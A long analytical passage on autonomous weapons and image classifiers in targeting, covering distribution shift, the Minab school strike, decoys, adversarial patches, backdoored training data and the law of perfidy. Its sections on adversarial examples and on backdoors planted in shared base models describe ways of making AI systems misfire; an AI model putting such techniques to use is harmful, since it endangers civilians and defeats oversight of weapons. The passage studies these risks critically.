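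Developers can also give more weight to rare cases. Only 20 of the army's 1,000 pictures show a vehicle on the unexpected kind of ground. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group of pictures has the highest loss, so these 20 can count for as much as the other 980. Deep feature reweighting takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect barrels and that the last layer gives them too little weight. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) describes this requirement as the core signal being recoverable.

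Both methods require someone to know that the ground is the problem and label pictures accordingly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares them with methods that need fewer such labels or none. It judges all of the methods mainly by worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group it handles worst. This measure also makes sense for weapons, because the worst group might be civilian lorries on sand.

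Delzer and Bender tested remedies under harsher conditions than most earlier studies. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures for training and checking, and the rarest groups made up 1 per cent of them. That left eight pictures of such a group for training and two for choosing between versions of the network. Accuracy on two pictures can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and Delzer and Bender found that developers could not choose reliably on this basis. Armies may well face the same shortage, since they are unlikely to have many pictures of enemy vehicles in unusual places before a war.

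Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in the comparison. It alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. It needs no group labels and improved networks even when examples were scarce. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a second network trained on unbiased data. Developers who have only biased data would need human experts to judge the pictures instead.

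### A perfect view of the vehicle

If one of these remedies worked completely, a network would respond only to the vehicle itself and could recognise a T-72 on any ground and from any angle. But the labels in MSTAR are types of vehicle, so even a perfect score would not show that the network can tell whose tank it is or whether the crew has surrendered.

Developers could try to train a network on the legal category directly by labelling each picture "military objective" or "civilian object". Pictures of tanks would mostly teach it to recognise tanks. The method could not work for a truck that the army requisitions for a day, because the truck looks the same once its owner has it back. A network gives the same answer to the same image, so whatever its weights are, it would misclassify the truck either during the requisition or afterwards.

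## What happens when the correlation changes

The requisitioned truck illustrates only one way for a correlation to break, and some of the others are easier to repair. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a system on and what the system meets in use. Three forms of it matter for weapons:

- *Appearance.* The same kinds of object produce new signatures, for example because snow has covered the tanks or the drone carries a different camera.
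- *Mix.* Each kind of object looks as it did before, but some kinds have become rarer. An army withdraws, say, and leaves the road to buses and farmers.
- *Meaning.* An object keeps its signature but changes its legal status, as the truck does when it goes back to its owner.

Statisticians write x for the signature and y for the status. A change in appearance alters P(x | y), the probability of a signature given the status. A change in mix alters P(y), the share of objects that have each status. A change in meaning alters P(y | x), the probability of a status given the signature. These categories overlap because, by Bayes' rule, changes in appearance or mix usually alter P(y | x) as well. But only a change in meaning can make a correct identification of a particular object wrong while the object looks exactly the same.

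### Unfamiliar angles and bad weather

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experiment with a target-recognition program, according to the news site Defense One. The program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident in its answers. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

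His account is too brief to show what went wrong, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. But it fits Shaya's finding that networks misidentify vehicles from an angle missing from their training data. Weather can have a similar effect. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by the Air Force Times, the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

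Developers can often repair this kind of damage by collecting images from the new angle or in the snow, provided they know which conditions to expect.

### The same classifier on two roads

A change in the mix of military and civilian vehicles can do as much harm, even if the classifier works as it did in the test. Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. An army tests it on 1,000 vehicles, half of them military. It flags 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 98 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military.

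The army then uses the classifier on a road with a different mix of vehicles, where only 20 in every 1,000 are military. It flags 19 of those and about 20 civilian vehicles, so only about 49 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military. If the civilian vehicles also look different, because local farmers drive machinery that raises the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the classifier flags 98 civilian vehicles along with the same 19 military ones, and the figure falls to about 16 per cent.

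| | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, 500 military vehicles in 1,000 | 475 | 10 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Road, 20 in 1,000 | 19 | 19.6 | 49.2% | 97.9% |
| Road with farm machinery, 20 in 1,000 | 19 | 98 | 16.2% | 90.1% |

In general, if p is the proportion of vehicles that are military, t the proportion of those that the classifier flags and f the false-alarm rate, then

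share of flagged vehicles that are military = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. It rises between the test and the road because nearly all the vehicles on the road are civilian, and the classifier classifies 98 per cent of those correctly. To bring the share of flagged vehicles that are military back up to 98 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,450. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the classifier on about 7,300 civilian vehicles from the area without a false alarm.

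A test score therefore describes only how a weapon performs in a particular place. The ICRC argues from a similar point that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack under the law, even if the weapon itself is lawful.

The mix can also change because a campaign is going well. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes reports that by July 2026, about five months into the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. As real targets become scarce, a larger share of what a classifier flags will be false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same.

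The mix also helps explain why an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait mistakenly shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight profile met the stored criteria. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew got no reply from the Tornado's identification system, which had probably failed, and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

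The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties would make about four such mistakes in 41,000. The same error rate might be acceptable in a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft, which is closer to what Patriot's designers had prepared for.

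Commanders who know the mix can correct for it. A flag from the classifier on the road multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 95/2, or 47.5. Starting odds of one to one become 47.5 to one, while starting odds of one to 49 become slightly worse than even. With the correction, a commander can see that a flag is not enough to justify an attack, although the classifier is no better at telling vehicles apart.

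### The bus that went back to its passengers

A change in what a feature indicates is harder to correct because the sensor may have nothing new to detect. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time but returns to purely civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it.

Suppose a commander learns at noon that a blue bus is taking a platoon to the front, and releases a loitering munition that recognises buses of that model and colour. The bus drops the soldiers off at 12.40 and starts back with a load of villagers. At 1.10 the munition finds the bus and destroys it. A better camera would have made this strike more likely, because the munition correctly recognised the vehicle that had been a military objective at noon. The commander could have prevented the strike by giving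 the munition a shorter time limit, or by having someone watch the bus and call off the attack once the soldiers got out.

The timing of the legal assessment therefore matters. The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, although it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. If the attack began only when the weapon selected the bus, nobody would be assessing its legality at that moment. The ICRC therefore wants commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, and to allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. Such changes include a bus dropping off its passengers.

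The ICRC also concludes that autonomous weapons should attack only targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same until the strike, which is one reason it wants to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank, for example, remains a military object, though its crew may surrender before the strike.

The most important factor is how long the information has to remain true. That was two minutes for the missile fired at the occupied farmhouse. It may be several hours for a loitering munition, and it can be more than ten years for an entry in a target database.

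### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November, so most of what is public comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

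According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used outdated data to work out the target coordinates. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied a code that labelled the building a military target. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but it was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Its walls were blue and pink. The Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website.

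The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary (Kaine, 2026) that officials had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

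People had put the school building on the target list years earlier, and none of these accounts describes an image classifier mistaking it for a base. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

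Later reports gave software a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg report from September. In it, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes. The system was Maven, which combines data from more than 150 sources. According to Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the source data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

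These accounts are compatible. People supplied the false label, and some of the staff who used the software seem to have trusted the software to catch errors of that kind. The database entry was therefore the proxy for the building's current use. The entry recorded real evidence when an analyst first identified the building as part of the base, but it no longer had any connection with the building's use after the building became a school. Most other entries may still have been correct, so "in the database" could remain a good correlate of "military" across the whole list while being wrong about Minab.

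The same kind of mistake had already happened in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The American airstrike on the embassy killed three people.

At Minab, unlike in the bus example, anyone who checked recent images for a change could have seen it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right if the reports are accurate, because the military already had the information it needed.

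### Control or luck

If a proxy worked yesterday and fails today, the failure does not by itself show that the attacker was only lucky yesterday rather than in control. Suppose the engine-heat weapon is used in a desert that civilians have left. It hits only enemy armour on Monday, but on Tuesday a family drives home and it destroys their car. Monday's attacks may still have been controlled, just as a thermometer that breaks on Tuesday may have worked on Monday.

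As with the guards in the valley, the answer depends on whether anyone on Monday would have seen a car coming and warned the commander in time. If so, the commander had control on Monday and lost it later, perhaps because the guards left. If not, Monday's good result was partly luck, although the attacks may still have been safe in Sosa's sense if the family was hundreds of miles away.

Minab gives some evidence about a real process because the building's status changed. The base was fenced off from the school by 2016, an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, and the target entry was still wrong in 2026. The entry was true while the building was in military use, but if it would have been left in place for years after becoming false, it was not tracking the building's use even then. The evidence is inconclusive because the process may once have worked better. Jack Shanahan, a retired general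 who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism.

Nobody can check every target continuously, so a reasonable standard has to compare how often analysts check targets with how quickly the targets' status can change. As a hypothetical example, suppose each object on a list of 1,000 has a 1 in 200 chance of losing its military use in any year. After ten years without checks, about 49 entries would be wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰)). The list would still be about 95 per cent correct, but forces that struck every target on it would hit dozens of places that are no longer military. If analysts checked the whole list every year and corrected it, there would never be more than about five errors. For scale, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the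 first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

One objection is that this standard would also condemn the strikes on the naval base next to the school, if they relied on records of the same age. The base was a military objective, and a fresh check would have confirmed it. But if nobody checked, the planners were assuming that the base hadn't changed, just as they were with the school. Bases change use less often than buses do, so the assumption was less reckless for the base, but ten years is still a long time to go without checking.

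### Holding fire when inputs look unfamiliar

One safeguard is abstention, in which the system gives no answer, or the weapon holds fire, when something seems wrong with its input. This fits the legal presumption of civilian status, but it can be dangerous in missile defence. If the Tornado had been a missile and the Patriot crew had held fire, it might have killed them.

The usual methods for detecting changes in appearance look for inputs on which the network has low confidence, or which produce internal values far from those of the training examples. Confidence can be misleading, as in the Air Force program, which was 90 per cent confident when it was mostly wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, argues that the problem is more basic than poor calibration. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the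 features that separate the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has some of those features. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. By the same reasoning, a network trained on tanks and lorries could be very confident that a combine harvester with a long unloading pipe is a tank. These methods can catch some strange inputs, but a high confidence score is not evidence that the input is familiar.

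A change in mix does not make any single vehicle look unfamiliar, so a monitor has to watch the overall rate of flags. In the road example, the classifier flags 48.5 per cent of vehicles in the test but only 3.86 per cent on the road. If q is the proportion it flags, the proportion of vehicles that are military is

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

With q = 0.0386, f = 0.02 and t = 0.95, this gives 0.02, or 20 military vehicles in 1,000, which is correct. The monitor calculates the new mix without anyone labeling a vehicle.

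But the formula assumes that the error rates have stayed the same. When the farm machinery raises the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the classifier flags 11.7 per cent of vehicles. A monitor that still uses the old rate of 2 per cent will estimate that there are about 104 military vehicles instead of 20, and that 85 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military. The true figure is 16 per cent. Somebody would have to check a sample of the flagged vehicles to discover the error. A single-shot munition also has no series of results to monitor.

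To detect a change in meaning, a monitor needs information from outside the sensor, such as the date of the last check. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, targeting platforms already include functions that flag how old data are and prompt further verification. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. That comparison could well have flagged the school, but it would not flag a bus that is used for something else for an afternoon.

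Language models that summarise intelligence could also decline to answer when their information is out of date. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* on questions they should not have answered outright, including some that depended on outdated information. The models often answered anyway, and extra training in reasoning made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average. More recent models may do better, but an army would need to test this separately, because a model can become much more capable without getting better at abstaining.

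People also have to act on a warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases had shown senior American commanders warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. If much of the intelligence behind a target list is old, many targets will carry warnings, and commanders will have to delay many attacks or get used to overriding the warnings. A stricter design would keep a target off the strike list until an analyst had confirmed it with recent images. That requires enough analysts, and the Pentagon had been cutting some of the relevant staff. Bloomberg's sources said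 it had reduced its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike.

Checks after a strike can at least keep the same error from happening again. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. By early July, more than four months after the attack, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation had replaced it. Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

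## Decoys, disguise and adversarial inputs

An enemy who knows what a weapon responds to has good reason to try to break the link between signature and target, which nobody was trying to do at Minab or on the road where the mix of vehicles changed. Engineers call it spoofing when someone produces or hides a signature to make a system misclassify its source.

Suppose ten tanks are in a desert that civilians have left, and an attacker has ten single-shot weapons that strike engine heat. Each weapon picks a different hot object at random, so together they destroy all ten tanks. For about the price of one tank, the defender can put out 30 heaters that the sensor cannot distinguish from engines. Only one hot object in four is now a tank, so the weapons destroy 2.5 tanks on average. The attacker can respond by sending a drone to look at each target first. The drone recognises every heater, but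 the delay lets four tanks escape. The table gives the defender's loss in tanks, including the cost of any heaters.

| | No heaters | 30 heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker relies on heat | 10 | 3.5 |
| Attacker checks first | 6 | 7 |

If the attacker relies on heat, the defender gains by buying heaters, and the attacker then gains by checking. But if the attacker always checks, the heaters waste money, and when the defender stops buying them the attacker can go back to relying on heat. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best by varying its choice unpredictably. If the defender uses heaters with probability d, the defender's expected loss is 10 − 6.5d when the attacker relies on heat and 6 + d when the attacker checks. The defender should set d to 8/15, which makes the two losses equal. By the same reasoning, the attacker should rely on heat alone with probability 2/15.

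Heat was a perfect proxy in this desert before a weapon used it, because nobody had a reason to put heaters there. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Tests on data collected before a weapon enters service are therefore weak evidence of how reliable its proxy will be afterwards. The ICRC lists spoofing and other deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

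### Decoys in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. In August, a senior Ukrainian official told *The Washington Post* that the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine gained by publicising this figure, but an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

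Russia uses decoys to exhaust air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending against Ukraine. Defenders often cannot tell on radar which drones carry explosives, so they may fire scarce ammunition at decoys made of plywood and foam.

These decoys mostly deceived people watching video or radar screens. The car tyres that Russia laid over the wings of bombers at Engels air base, visible in satellite images from 2023, may instead deceive software. A person looking at the images can still recognise the bombers. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably there to protect the aircraft from drones, and that nobody knew whether they would have any effect. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of how to confuse image recognition,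 because many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Neither side has published figures on how many weapons the tyres defeated.

### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier changes its answer but a person would not. The altered dog pictures in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues were adversarial examples. To make one, somebody keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for a change to the image that increases the network's error.

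Such a change can be very small because a network combines contributions from many pixels. Suppose an invisible change to one pixel lowers the score for "tank" by 0.001. Making a change with the same effect to each of 10,000 pixels would lower the score by 10, which could easily be enough to change the label without a person noticing any difference in the picture.

An army usually cannot alter the image inside an enemy's camera, so it has to change the scene. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration that this is possible. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made Google's image classifier label it a rifle with about 90 per cent confidence, even as they turned it around.

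Adversarial patterns are harder to use on vehicles seen from the air, since they have to survive printing, changing light and distance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) summarises earlier tests, which disagreed. Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around cars and found that they worked against an overhead detector. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches became less effective as the camera moved away. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks were much harder to carry out than people had thought, and that the real threat might be lower.

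Two studies from 2026 also found that results on a computer are a poor guide to results outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patches against a detector they had full knowledge of. On the computer, patches laid on the ground around a car worked best, lowering the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by an average of 85.5 per cent. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed in view. Simulating bad weather while designing the patches did not reliably improve them.

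Shrestha and colleagues tested roof decals against several kinds of recognition model. They compared each decal with a control of the same size, because covering part of a roof may itself make a car harder to recognise. The computed pattern did not raise the success rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the control on any of the four detectors, so most of the apparent effect came from having an object on the roof. The pattern had a larger effect on some models that label every pixel. The researchers detected no effect when they printed the decals and photographed them, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate they had predicted by simulation. The true rate could have been as high as 13.3 per cent.

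The published evidence therefore does not show that a printed pattern can dependably hide a vehicle from a drone. It is also weak evidence that armies are safe from visual deception, because the studies are small and test subtle patterns, whereas an enemy can use tyres, which are cheap and require no calculation. Defences also need testing against an enemy who adapts. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial car detectors, distinguishes an attacker who knows nothing about the defence from one who designs the patch to defeat it. A defence tested only against the first kind of attacker may fail once an enemy captures a weapon and studies it.

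### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects somebody, intending to betray that confidence. The treaty's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The same article permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing confidence in legal protection, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Article 38 also prohibits improper use of the red cross and other protective signs and signals, even if nobody is harmed.

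| Deception | Example | Status under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy draws fire | A heater in an empty field | Lawful ruse |
| A disguise avoids fire | A net that hides a tank's heat | Lawful ruse |
| A false protected sign avoids fire | A red cross on an ammunition lorry | Prohibited, and perfidy if used to kill, injure or capture |
| A target signature is on civilians | A heat source or pattern on a bus | Unlawful if harm to civilians is the aim, disputed if it is only foreseeable |

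Placing a decoy near civilians can make it unlawful, because the defender must take constant care to spare them. A heater used as a decoy is a lawful ruse in an empty field but may break the law beside a block of flats. A rocket launcher disguised as a grain lorry falls between camouflage and a false claim to protection. If its crew uses the disguise to get close enough to kill, they seem to be feigning civilian status.

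The bus in the last row does not fit the definition of perfidy, because the deception makes civilians look like targets instead of making fighters look protected. Other rules apply, and Kwik argues that they depend on what the deceiver intends and can foresee. If an insurgent hands out bags at a market, and the pattern on the bags makes an enemy's gun turret fire on shoppers, the insurgent is attacking civilians with the enemy's weapon. More often the deceiver may not care what the weapon hits, as long as it misses the tanks. In Kwik's historical example, Britain fed Germany false reports in the Second World War, presumably to keep bombs away from military targets, and the reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods.

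Lawyers disagree about that case. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, treats spoofers as attackers if they intend to cause indiscriminate strikes, but apparently not if they only foresee them. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, thinks that someone who merely turns violence away from its intended target, which he calls a "parry", does not become the attacker. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* similarly suggests that if a defender deflects a weapon without aiming it at anything else, the violence remains the act of the state that fired it. Kwik would treat spoofers as attackers even when they do not intend the harm, if they can reasonably foresee it. He argues persuasively, at least for patterns that people cannot see, that the weapon's user may have no chance of noticing the pattern before the weapon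 fires, so only the spoofer can protect the civilians. The user still has to take every feasible precaution, because one side's violations never release the other from its duties.

### Can anyone betray a machine?

The definition of perfidy refers to an enemy's confidence and belief, and an autonomous weapon has neither. Kwik (2024) prefers to read the rule as protecting only people. On that reading, it is perfidy if a spoofed display leads a human operator to call off a strike and the spoofer exploits this to kill, but not if the software holds fire by itself.

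The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which Kwik wrote with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, takes a broader view. In its main example, a surveillance system detects a convoy that is transmitting humanitarian identification codes and moving like a medical evacuation. The system recommends holding fire, and a second system accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the uncrewed convoy releases loitering munitions that kill the defenders. The article argues that a machine relies on a signal in the legally relevant sense if the signal causes it to hold back as the law requires. The rule against perfidy exists to keep signs of protection trustworthy, and abuse makes them less trustworthy whether a person or a machine reads them.

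This reading seems better because the commander who set the system to respect those codes trusted them, and the enemy exploited that trust through the machine. The disagreement matters less for recognised signs, since Article 38 prohibits their misuse without mentioning anyone's beliefs.

Patterns that no person would recognise as a sign are harder to classify legally. An army might transmit a signal that sounds like noise but causes an enemy classifier to output "medical convoy". Kwik suggests that making soldiers invisible to a system resembles camouflage, while making the system label them civilians may be closer to perfidy. But many weapons may have only two outputs, "target" and "not a target", and then the two cases look the same from outside, so a court would need evidence of what the spoofer intended. Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of imaginary civilians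 on the roof of a barracks, so that it holds fire to avoid excessive harm. He doubts that this counts as using human shields, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

Article 36 warned in 2019 that weapons built to spare anything marked with a red cross could put the emblem itself at risk. If an enemy learns that the marking automatically stops a strike, it can shield military vehicles by painting red crosses on them. Suppose 20 ambulances work near the front and an army paints red crosses on 20 ammunition lorries. Half the vehicles with the emblem are then military, and the other side may be tempted to program its weapons to ignore the emblem, which would leave the ambulances unprotected. The Lieber Institute article calls this a compliance paradox: the more reliably a machine spares anything with a protected sign, the easier it is to exploit.

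An enemy can abuse the red cross in the same way against soldiers who respect it, yet the emblem has survived. A machine is more predictable than a soldier, because an enemy can find out exactly which marking stops it and use that marking every time. This is a reason to punish misuse and to look for other signs that a vehicle is really an ambulance, though it would be a poor reason to build weapons that cannot recognise a red cross.

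### Decoys fool people too

The wooden launchers fooled people, and armies deceived each other long before they had computers. So it is fair to say that spoofing is no special objection to autonomous weapons when a person looking at the same sensor data would make the same mistake, as with a heater that looks exactly like an engine on a thermal camera.

Other deceptions work only on machines. Paul Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a test in which American marines had to approach a camera system that engineers had spent days training to detect people. Two marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though any human sentry would have noticed the moving box. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, similarly write that adversarial tests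 expose potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily detect and avoid. Kwik contrasts a human observer, who may mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, with a network that might cope with the snow but fail because of a bumper sticker.

Errors can also be correlated across a fleet. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 10 per cent chance of falling for a certain trick. If their errors are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 run the same software and meet the trick in the same conditions, there could be a 10 per cent chance that all of them fail and a 90 per cent chance that none does. The average is ten failures in both cases, but only the second fleet has a real chance of failing completely. An enemy would improve its odds by testing tricks on a captured weapon until one worked, then using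 that trick against the rest.

Tampering during development could have the same result. Someone can create a backdoor by corrupting the training data so that a network behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. Kwik compares this to soldiers whose training secretly included an order to rush into any room with a red carpet. Their commander would not discover this in exercises without red carpets. Since many weapons may share one base model, a single backdoor could briefly give an enemy influence over all of them. The Pentagon has compared this weakness to a monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop.

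People make correlated errors too, when they share a doctrine or a faulty target list. But two sentries see and behave differently, and one can point out a disguise that the other missed. Engineers who learn of a trick in time can correct every copy of the software at once. Armies can also reduce the correlation by using different models. Shrestha and colleagues found that a decal worked better against some models than others, so a trick that defeats one part of a mixed fleet may not defeat another. Different models may still share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

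### The enemy's share of control

Spoofing lets the enemy influence where a weapon fires without hacking it. In the desert, the attacker chooses the area and the time, but the defender helps choose which spots the weapons hit by placing heaters. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) observe in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that hardly anyone took such deliberate interference seriously until recently, and argue that it changes what human control requires.

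The presence of an enemy also helps determine which situations the tracking test should cover. A heater in an empty farm cart is far-fetched in peacetime, so a test could reasonably ignore it. In war, it becomes likely if an enemy gains by putting it there. A weapon used against a capable enemy therefore has to pass the restraint test in situations the enemy could easily create, as well as those that arise by accident. The guards in the valley would have to watch for somebody bringing in heaters as well as for a family driving home.

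Under the Oslo Manual, someone who seizes control of an enemy's weapon takes on responsibility according to how much control they have and for how long. While the two sides are still contesting control, according to the manual, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. Kwik worries that each side could then call the other the attacker, and neither would take the precautions that protect civilians.

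Enemies have long influenced where shells land, for example by lighting fires in an empty camp. An officer deceived this way has at least judged the camp to be a target, and can stop firing when a scout reports that it is empty. Stopping an attack by the engine-heat weapon requires someone who can still call it off and who has a view of the target that the enemy has not spoofed in the same way.

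## Selecting people by their data and behaviour

A tank remains a military object while its crew decides whether to surrender, but the crew's protection depends on that decision. People can also make the same movements with different intentions. A camera would record the same theft of weapons from a base whether the thief meant to sell them or give them to the enemy but, as the ICRC points out, only a thief helping the enemy is a lawful target.

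### Surrender

The ICRC also gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. A soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire may make similar movements, and the sensor data could be hard to tell apart. Several seconds of video would often be enough to distinguish them, since empty hands that stay in the air look unlike an aimed rifle. But soldiers have no agreed way to surrender. Belgium, Cameroon and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may give no sign of surrender. Some are unconscious, some gesture incoherently in pain, and some move towards enemy lines to get medical care, as an attacker might.

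In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, gestured to a Ukrainian attack drone that he wanted to live. The drone's operators, who were watching on video, dropped him a note telling him to follow it, and he walked behind it into captivity. No rule defined his gestures, but the operators understood them because they could see his situation.

Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire on anyone with raised, empty hands. That would save some lives, but not those of people who cannot make the gesture, such as unconscious soldiers, whom the law also protects. The ICRC warns that targeting people with weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may break the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The danger is greatest with swarms, because later weapons would hit soldiers whom earlier ones had already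 wounded.

Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, and armies use them lawfully. But an observer who sees soldiers climbing out of a trench with their hands up can tell the gunners to stop, while nobody can call off a drone that has no radio link.

### Signature strikes

Armies were selecting people to attack by patterns of behaviour well before they had weapons that could do so without a human. In a signature strike, a drone crew attacks unidentified people because they behave in ways that intelligence officers associate with militants. The United States began such strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and later used them in Yemen.

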